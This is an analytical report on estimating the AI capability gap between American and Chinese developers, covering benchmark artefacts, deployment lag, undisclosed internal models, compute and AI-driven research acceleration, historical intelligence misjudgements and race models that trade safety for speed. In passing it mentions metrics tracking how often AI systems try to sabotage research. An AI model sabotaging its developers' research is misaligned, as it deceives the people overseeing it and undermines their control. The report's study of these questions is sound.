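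A model's score depends partly on the software around it, called a harness, which gives the model tools and manages its memory of earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness is fairer for ranking developers because they all get the same one, but the higher score better shows what OpenAI can do with its own model. It would be a mistake to compare Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness.

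The wording of a prompt can change how models rank. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the mathematics tests, about the same as the best American models, when it was given a prompt written by its Chinese developer, Z.ai. Its scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, a drop that would have made it look clearly worse than those models.

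Developers' own results can understate the gap, by about six months in the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have inflated its scores, since CAISI reproduced one of them, on a set of graduate-level science questions. A later Chinese model fits this explanation. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives Moonshot's own score on a coding test as 65.7%, slightly below the 67.2% that an independent tester reported.

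Imitation of a stronger model is harder to correct for. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through large-scale distillation. Distillation can produce real ability, and to that extent the follower's higher score is accurate. The score misleads if the follower has copied little beyond what common tests measure, or if an analyst uses it to judge how fast the follower could advance alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores imply. GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation well, because its cyber skills were ahead of its general ability. CAISI found it level with an American model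 from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

### Published gaps and why they differ

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months. All of them cover only models that outsiders could test.

The smallest estimates are usually percentages. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Less than three weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of eight months. These figures needn't conflict. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are only 3% apart on the Epoch index, but that gap corresponds to more than four months. The percentage also depends on where the index sets zero. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 8% apart.

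The table compares CAISI's results with lags calculated from Epoch's trend line. Each calculated lag is the time from when the line reached a model's score to that model's release.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Epoch AI score (90% interval) | Months behind trend line | Closest US model, according to CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 9.2 | GPT-5, about 8 months older |
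| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 8.6 | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.1 | No overall comparison |

The two organisations use related methods. CAISI also estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, but it works with individual questions and gives them all the same slope. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek has about a 7% chance.

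CAISI's and Epoch's estimates differ by about a month for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is within the random error, and by more than two months for GLM-5.2. But Epoch's intervals for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 overlap, so its data don't rule out CAISI's view that the two models are about equal.

The estimated lead also depends on which model represents China. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Epoch scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, at 151.0, about seven and a half months behind the trend line. Using Kimi K2.6 instead of V4 Pro would cut the estimated lead by about a month and a half, but the two models' intervals overlap, so their true order is uncertain.

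Averages over long periods hide this movement. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four months to 14. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That figure is not directly comparable with the seven-month average for China, because it covers only recent models and because companies in either country can release open models or keep them closed.

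Epoch puts the open models' average gap at 8 points, which is harder to reconcile with their four-month lag. By the conversion formula, 8 points is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Jumps between releases may explain part of the difference. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 160 in May, and a follower reaches 151 in June. Measured in months, the follower is only one month behind, because the leader first passed 151 in May. But it is 9 points behind, and at the leader's average pace between January and May, gaining 9 points takes almost four months.

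The date of a comparison also matters, because a follower tends to look closest on the day it releases a model and then slips back as the leader releases new ones. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth. The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the same index when it came out in October, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). An analyst who measures the gap only when a Chinese model comes out will underestimate the average gap.

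A change to an index can look like a change in a model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points and fourth place. In early December EconoTimes put its score at 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. A fall that large most likely reflects a revised index or a different test setting, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress. Indices do need revising. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using a single set of benchmarks for all past models is a mistake, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Epoch's method puts old and new tests on one scale, if enough models have taken both.

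EconoTimes also reported the shortest recent lag, with Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a closed American model within 93 days. That figure comes from the Progress Index, which launched only in late October 2026 and so has little track record. The figure is the time taken to match one particular model, which may not have been the best available. On the same index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, so an American company can be further behind the leader than a Chinese one.

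The picture is different for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of milestones reached in attacking browser software | 24% | 32% | 76% |
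| ExploitBench: tasks where the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average of 76% comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest models tested earlier.

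A gap of 44 percentage points looks much larger than the 3% gap on the Epoch index, but it may not be much longer in months. CAISI had scored GPT-5.5, released in April, at 41% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 still trailed an American model almost three months older. However, if the best American scores really rose from around 41% to 76% between April and July, 44 points could represent only a few months of progress. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment and 24% in the joint one. AISI and CAISI also give a wide interval for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability, since their estimate rests on this single benchmark.

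Comparison with Epoch's trend line gives no sign that CAISI exaggerates the American lead. CAISI's estimate of the lag was about a month shorter than the trend line implies for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and more than two months shorter for GLM-5.2. An analyst might suspect exaggeration because CAISI belongs to a government competing in the race it measures. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

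## Estimating capability and speed that a rival has not disclosed

A rival may have a better model than any that outsiders can test. To estimate what it is holding back, analysts correct the rival's release dates for the deployment lag, count the resources it can put into research, and look for signs that AI is doing more of that research.

### Correcting release dates for deployment lag

Release dates give the right gap only if both developers wait equally long before releasing. Otherwise

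observed gap = true gap + (B's lag − A's lag),

where A is the developer that releases first. Suppose A releases its models after 2 months and B after 5. A reaches some level of capability in January and releases in March, while B reaches it in February and releases in July. The releases are 4 months apart, but the true gap is 1 month. If B had released in May, it would have had the capability in December, a month before A.

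Between the United States and China, the correction probably goes the other way and lengthens the American lead. ChinaTalk, for example, added two months. But outsiders don't know how long companies in either country wait, on average, before releasing a model. If American companies wait zero to four months longer than Chinese ones, a seven-month gap between releases could mean a true lead of seven to 11 months.

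A change in the lag between finishing an improvement and releasing it also distorts estimates of speed. Suppose a developer finishes two equal improvements six months apart, but holds the first for two months and the second for five. The releases will be nine months apart, so the developer will seem to be moving a third more slowly than it is. Anthropic's pause on general releases in late 2026 could mislead its rivals in this way. A long lag can also undermine an agreement to slow down, because the other parties discover a breach late.

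Some models have no single release date. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers released several models only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. An analyst could date such a model from its first limited release or from its general release. Release dates can also differ by country. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of the releases in GovAI's data in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

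### Evidence about unreleased models

Outsiders sometimes learn about a private model from its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and disclosed a significant jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development.

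The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers 11 weeks of access to its staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of those models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and the other two by October. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Model 2 had been private for more than three months.

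Including models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimate of how much its progress had sped up, but not by much. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 times its earlier rate alongside Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was 1.9, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it was higher because it included these newer models. The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, claiming that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. The private models make that reading harder to defend, but 1.7 was already a clear acceleration, and it lies within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

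The faster a developer progresses, the more undisclosed capability it has, even if its deployment lag stays the same. A developer that gains 1 point a month and releases each model after three months is 3 points ahead of its public models. At 1.9 times the speed, it is 5.7 points ahead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that the gap between private and public capability could widen if AI speeds up research. The report says an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

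Companies may never release some models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. One predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The public models would then permanently understate the company's capability, and correcting for deployment lag would not fix the estimate. Other participants expected commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting to reveal capabilities. These are predictions from a small group, not measurements of what companies do.

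A government can order domestic companies to report on their private models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a company may be able to use a system internally without reporting it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report benchmark scores for internal models at least every 90 days, along with the share of internal computing that these models use. They would give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted auditors, because competitors who saw a company shift its computing towards internal research might speed up their own research.

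### Chips, data centres, staff and algorithms

A developer can hide a model more easily than the resources used to build it. Estimates often start with chip counts, but these vary widely. IFP estimated the American advantage at about 16 to one. In May 2025, Epoch AI placed about 75% of the performance of the large AI computing clusters it knew of in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The two estimates measure different things. Epoch sorted clusters by location, so China's share would leave out chips that a Chinese company rents abroad, and its data covered about 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch's estimate is also much older than IFP's, and the ratio may have changed since.

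The estimated lead varies widely across this range. IFP's ratio of 16 is four doublings and its expected lead was 13 months, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds a little over three months. A ratio of eight would then give a lead of about ten months, and a ratio of five about seven and a half, which is close to Epoch's average gap of seven months between released models. A smaller American advantage in chips could therefore explain why that gap is shorter than IFP expected, even if distillation played no part.

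Satellite images and electricity records can reveal data centres that a rival has not announced. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that US intelligence use grid data to track the power consumption of Chinese data centres. Power limits how many chips a site can run. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site can run 50,000 to 67,000 chips.

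Power consumption doesn't show what the chips are doing. If two rivals have identical data centres, but one uses 60% of its chips for research and the other 20%, the first has three times the research capacity. Visiting the data centres might not show how the chips have been used either. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a calculation leaves no comparable physical trace on a chip.

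Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to what analysts want to know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 many leading companies stopped publishing this figure for the first and largest stage of training, although EU law requires some disclosure. A US executive order had required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

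Even accurate figures for training compute can fail to show a change in the speed of progress. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A rival that judged Anthropic by training compute alone would have expected progress to continue at the old rate, although that rate had nearly doubled.

Staff numbers are easy to find on sites such as LinkedIn, but AI makes them harder to interpret. A company that automates its research may need fewer people, or it may hire more because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some tasks, such as choosing the direction of research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tracking headcount alongside other measures. A fall in headcount could also mean that the company has run short of money.

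Better algorithms let a developer reach the same score with less computing power. Analysts multiply this efficiency gain by the amount of computing power to get *effective compute*. If A has 16 times as much computing power as B but B's methods are four times as efficient, A has four times as much effective compute. Outsiders rarely know a rival's methods, and the value of a method can depend on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. An analyst who tests a rival's method on small models could therefore badly underestimate what the rival gains from it on large ones.

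### How inputs misled observers of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was four months old. Many American observers had expected export controls on chips to keep Chinese companies well behind. They had treated access to chips as a proxy for capability, and so overestimated the gap.

Many commentators then made the opposite mistake with a different input, the cost of training. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek had used about 2.8 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. That covered the final training run for V3 but left out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and also the further training that turned V3 into R1. Anyone who compared it with an American company's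 whole research budget would have greatly overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency.

Analysts still disagree about what R1 showed. Some saw a "Sputnik moment", a sign that the United States was losing its technological lead. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the panic as evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. She cites later analysis suggesting that simply extrapolating scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, could have predicted R1's performance. She also notes that the reported cost is disputed. The extrapolation argument would be more convincing if its proponents had published the forecast before R1 came out.

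The policy conclusions differed too. If chip controls had failed, the obvious response was for American companies to move faster. Several analysts instead argued that R1 strengthened the case for controls, since a company that uses chips so efficiently would gain even more from having more of them. R1's test scores could not settle this argument, because it depended on how many chips DeepSeek had and how much further it could have gone with more.

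### Estimating speed from the automation of research

If AI does a growing share of a developer's research, the developer may speed up before its released models show any improvement. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this automation and its effects. Some concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The table covers five that could help an analyst estimate speed.

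| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Reaching a given score takes less and less computing power | Better data; larger training runs |
| Use of computing power | A larger share runs the company's own AI research assistants | Weaker demand from customers |
| Capital share | Computing takes up more of the research budget | Higher chip prices; larger training runs |
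| Researchers' time | Less time writing code, more time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Less funding; a change of strategy |

The capital share is spending on computing as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $80 million on computing and $20 million on staff has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%, although AI is doing no more of the work than before.

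Chan and colleagues warn that many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. Progress may also not speed up steadily as automation increases. Research can be almost fully automated and still depend on people for one kind of decision. If AI then takes over those decisions, progress could accelerate sharply while the metrics barely change.

Measuring results avoids some of these problems. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If this means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic's rate without AI's contribution would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

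METR gave a wider range for the true acceleration on well-defined tasks, a factor of 1.3 to 3. If the old rate was 12 points a year, Anthropic would gain about 16 points in a year at the bottom of the range and 36 at the top. METR reached this range after 11 weeks inside the company. A competitor or foreign government working from public evidence should be even less certain.

The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because its tasks are easy to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research and concluded that their capabilities were becoming harder to measure. In one test, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none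 of the evaluations useful. AI may therefore be speeding up coding much more than the choice of what to study, and coding counts for more in the index. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But METR thought its estimate could prove too low if further automation speeds up research even more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

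Surveys of staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. They had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The employees' answers and the AECI could both be roughly right if the employees were thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI.

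Ratings from different companies can't be compared directly because companies measure automation against different standards. Chan and colleagues quote two of them. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is AI as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Converting OpenAI's standard into Anthropic's would require knowing how much faster a company would progress with that help, which nobody knows.

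Companies may also count AI's contribution differently. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code, but people rewrite or correct three-quarters of what it produces. The company could report that AI wrote 80% of its code, or that AI wrote 20% unaided. If a rival reported 40%, an analyst wouldn't know which company was further ahead. A company's own figures are more useful for tracking its progress over time, as long as it doesn't change its definitions. To compare companies, an independent organisation would have to apply the same method to each, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

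### Combining weak signs

Most signs of hidden progress are ambiguous, so an analyst must decide how much each one should change an estimate. The analyst can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they can estimate how often the sign would appear when the rival is close to some threshold and how often it would appear when the rival is not.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that the rival is close. The rival then begins work on an unusually large data centre, which it would do with probability 0.8 if it were close and 0.3 if it were not. The new probability is

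(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23%.

The same calculation may be easier to follow with whole numbers. In 1,000 such situations, the rival is close in 100 and not close in 900. The analyst sees a data centre in 80 of the 100 and in 270 of the 900. The rival is close in only 80 of these 350 sightings. Although a data centre is much more likely to appear when the rival is close, most sightings are false alarms because the rival usually isn't close.

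Suppose a second sign with the same probabilities also appears, for example several well-known researchers at the rival stop publishing. If the two signs are independent, both appear in 64 of the 100 cases where the rival is close and 81 of the 900 where it is not. The probability that the rival is close rises to 64 ÷ 145, or 44%. A third such sign, also independent, would raise it to 68%.

Two signs with the same cause are no stronger evidence than one. If the second sign is a jump in electricity demand from the same data centre, it will appear whenever the data centre does, so the probability stays at 23%. An analyst who treated the two signs as independent would report 44%. Analysts can easily make this mistake when two agencies rely on the same informant, or when several newspapers repeat a claim from one official.

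Failing to find a sign is also evidence, but only if the analyst would have seen the sign had it been there. If the analyst looks carefully and finds no data centre, the probability falls from 10% to about 3%.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 30% would reach 53% after the first sign. Two honest analysts can therefore agree about the data centre and how to interpret it but still disagree about whether the rival is probably close.

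### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A rival that knows others are watching can change what they see. If a company would announce a breakthrough with probability 0.8 whether or not it was close to one, an announcement would not change the analyst's 10% estimate that it is close. Concealment also weakens the evidence. If a rival that is close hides its data centre half the time, an analyst will see it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. Seeing a data centre would then raise the estimate to only 13%, and seeing none would lower it to only 9%.

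Companies have reason to appear to be progressing quickly when they need money or staff. Infobae noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied its research, and evidence of rapid progress could have attracted investors. This is a reason to value an outside assessment over the company's own claims, though it doesn't make METR's findings wrong. Selective reporting can mislead even if every published number is accurate. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results readily and leave out weak ones.

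Government agencies may exaggerate a rival's progress to protect their budgets or to justify moving faster. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any government project to build artificial general intelligence leave intelligence about foreign progress to a separate body. Separation would remove one motive for exaggeration but not all of them, because an intelligence body can also gain influence and money when a threat looks serious.

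Developers also have reasons to appear slower than they are. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might understate how much of their research is automated because they fear government intervention. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the US government to prepare for threats of force, possibly nuclear, from an adversary that believes an American project is close to a decisive advantage. A government that took this danger seriously would have reason to conceal its project's best results. Chinese companies also risk tighter export controls when they do well, as the reaction to R1 showed, and a company that had obtained restricted chips would not want to disclose them.

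Competition is a simpler reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell from a redaction whether the missing evidence would make Anthropic look faster or slower.

The same company may want investors to hear about rapid progress and regulators to hear that people remain firmly in charge of research. An analyst should therefore give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as a company admitting a failed training run while it is raising money. Evidence that is expensive to fake also deserves more weight. A large data centre in operation is stronger evidence than an announcement of one, because running it takes chips and electricity.

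### The German bomb and the missile gap

In two well-documented cases, estimates of a rival's hidden progress can be compared with what the rival had actually done. In 1942, American science administrators thought that Germany might be as much as a year ahead in developing an atomic bomb. They had good reason to worry, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Germany also had leading physicists, uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia, and a supply from occupied Norway of heavy water, which is useful for reactors.

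These inputs were real, but Germany did not turn them into a large weapons programme. Its army decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and physicists continued on a small scale. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago managed in December 1942. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely worked out that Germany had no large programme, and that November an Allied team called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it.

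Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and to set its pace. The later, more accurate estimate that Germany had no bomb did not slow the project down. More than 100,000 people worked on it at its height, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany had no bomb. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of its scientists later blamed the bomb's hurried and incautious development largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Her example is that the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in its first test. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so a mistaken estimate of German progress can't have been the immediate reason for accepting the risk.

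The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The feared Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. By September 1961, the official estimate of Soviet launchers had dropped to between 10 and 25. Later accounts put the number of missiles in service at about four.

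The early estimates described what Soviet factories could build if the government gave missiles priority. But Soviet leaders deployed very few of their first model, which was large and slow to prepare for launch, and waited for better ones. American analysts had used production capacity as a proxy for deployed missiles, much as an analyst today might use chips as a proxy for AI capability.

Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made his country look stronger than it was by boasting that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would get much of the money for new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. American spy planes found few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and some officers argued that the rest were elsewhere. Satellite photographs, which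 began to arrive in August 1960, covered far more ground and largely settled the question.

By then the estimate had influenced both spending and politics. The Eisenhower administration had expanded its missile programmes after Sputnik, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. As president, he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes in 1961, even as estimates of Soviet strength were falling. The build-up continued after the estimated gap had disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate was only one cause, since the armed forces and Congress had other reasons to want more missiles.

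American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949, it judged that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. An analyst who assumed from the German case that rivals are further behind than they seem would have been even more surprised.

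## Deciding how hard to race when the lead is uncertain

A leader that thinks its lead is narrow may cut safety testing to stay in front. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model of this choice to show that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other.

### A race that trades safety for speed

Two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, though the model allows more. Each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance is x − s, and the team with the higher performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

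A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point of performance. If μ is 10, the average capability gap between two teams is more than three points, so skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, either team can overtake a fully safe rival by giving up half of its own precautions.

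### When both teams know the lead

Suppose the leader's capability is higher than the laggard's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety S. The laggard can win only with a safety level below S − Δ, so winning is worth at most S − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)S, because S is the chance that the leader's AI is safe. The laggard is content to lose if

S − Δ ≤ (1 − e)S, or S ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The laggard's safety doesn't matter if it loses, so it can cut corners without making itself worse off. When Δ is below e, the laggard chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which brings its performance level with the leader's. The leader wins ties in this model, but would lose if it took any more precautions.

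With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 and the laggard chooses 0.03. The leader wins, with a 67% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would halve the risk. The leader's capability affects the risk only through the lead, so two very capable teams that are nearly level take as much risk as two weak teams separated by the same gap.

Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is

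e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

as long as μ is at least e.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that can't see its rival has to base its safety level on its own capability, x. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), or complete safety if x is larger than 1 + e.

To see why, suppose the team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. It would have won anyway with probability x/μ, so it loses ε × x/μ in expected safety. But it now beats some rivals that would have beaten it. Because more capable rivals also choose more safety, a rival's performance rises by only e/(1 + e) for each extra point of capability. The cut therefore lets the team overtake rivals in a capability range ε(1 + e)/e wide, and its rival is in that range with probability ε(1 + e)/(eμ). Beating such a rival is worth es more than losing to it, so the expected gain is ε(1 + e)s/μ. The gain equals the loss when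 s = x/(1 + e).

The average risk is then (1 + e)²/(3μ²), if μ is at least 1 + e. With μ at 2 and e at 0.9, the risk is 30%, compared with 38% when both teams know the lead. If the teams don't even know their own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With the same values of μ and e, they choose complete safety and the risk is zero. The table gives the risk for other values, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

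| μ | Enmity | Neither capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capability matters a lot, knowing the lead is much more dangerous than not knowing it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². A leader that knows the lead takes risks whenever its rival is close, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ.

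When capability and enmity are both low, as in the bottom row, a race is safer if the teams know the lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such races and to keep it private in others, though they add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Secrecy can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner from a larger group is less likely to be weak.

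The case where no team knows its own capability is the least realistic today, because developers constantly measure their own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers' knowledge of their rivals now falls between the other two cases.

### When a small lead decides less

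In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. If a state's performance is higher than its rival's by d, it wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 5, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. When m is 20, the same advantage gives 88%. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' original.

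A close race is much less dangerous when decisiveness is low. Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. Each wins half the time, so lowering safety by ε costs it ε/2. The cut raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cost equals the benefit when

s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and m at 20, each state chooses a safety level of 0.11, which means an 89% risk of disaster. At m = 5 the risk is 56%, and below about 2.2 both states choose complete safety.

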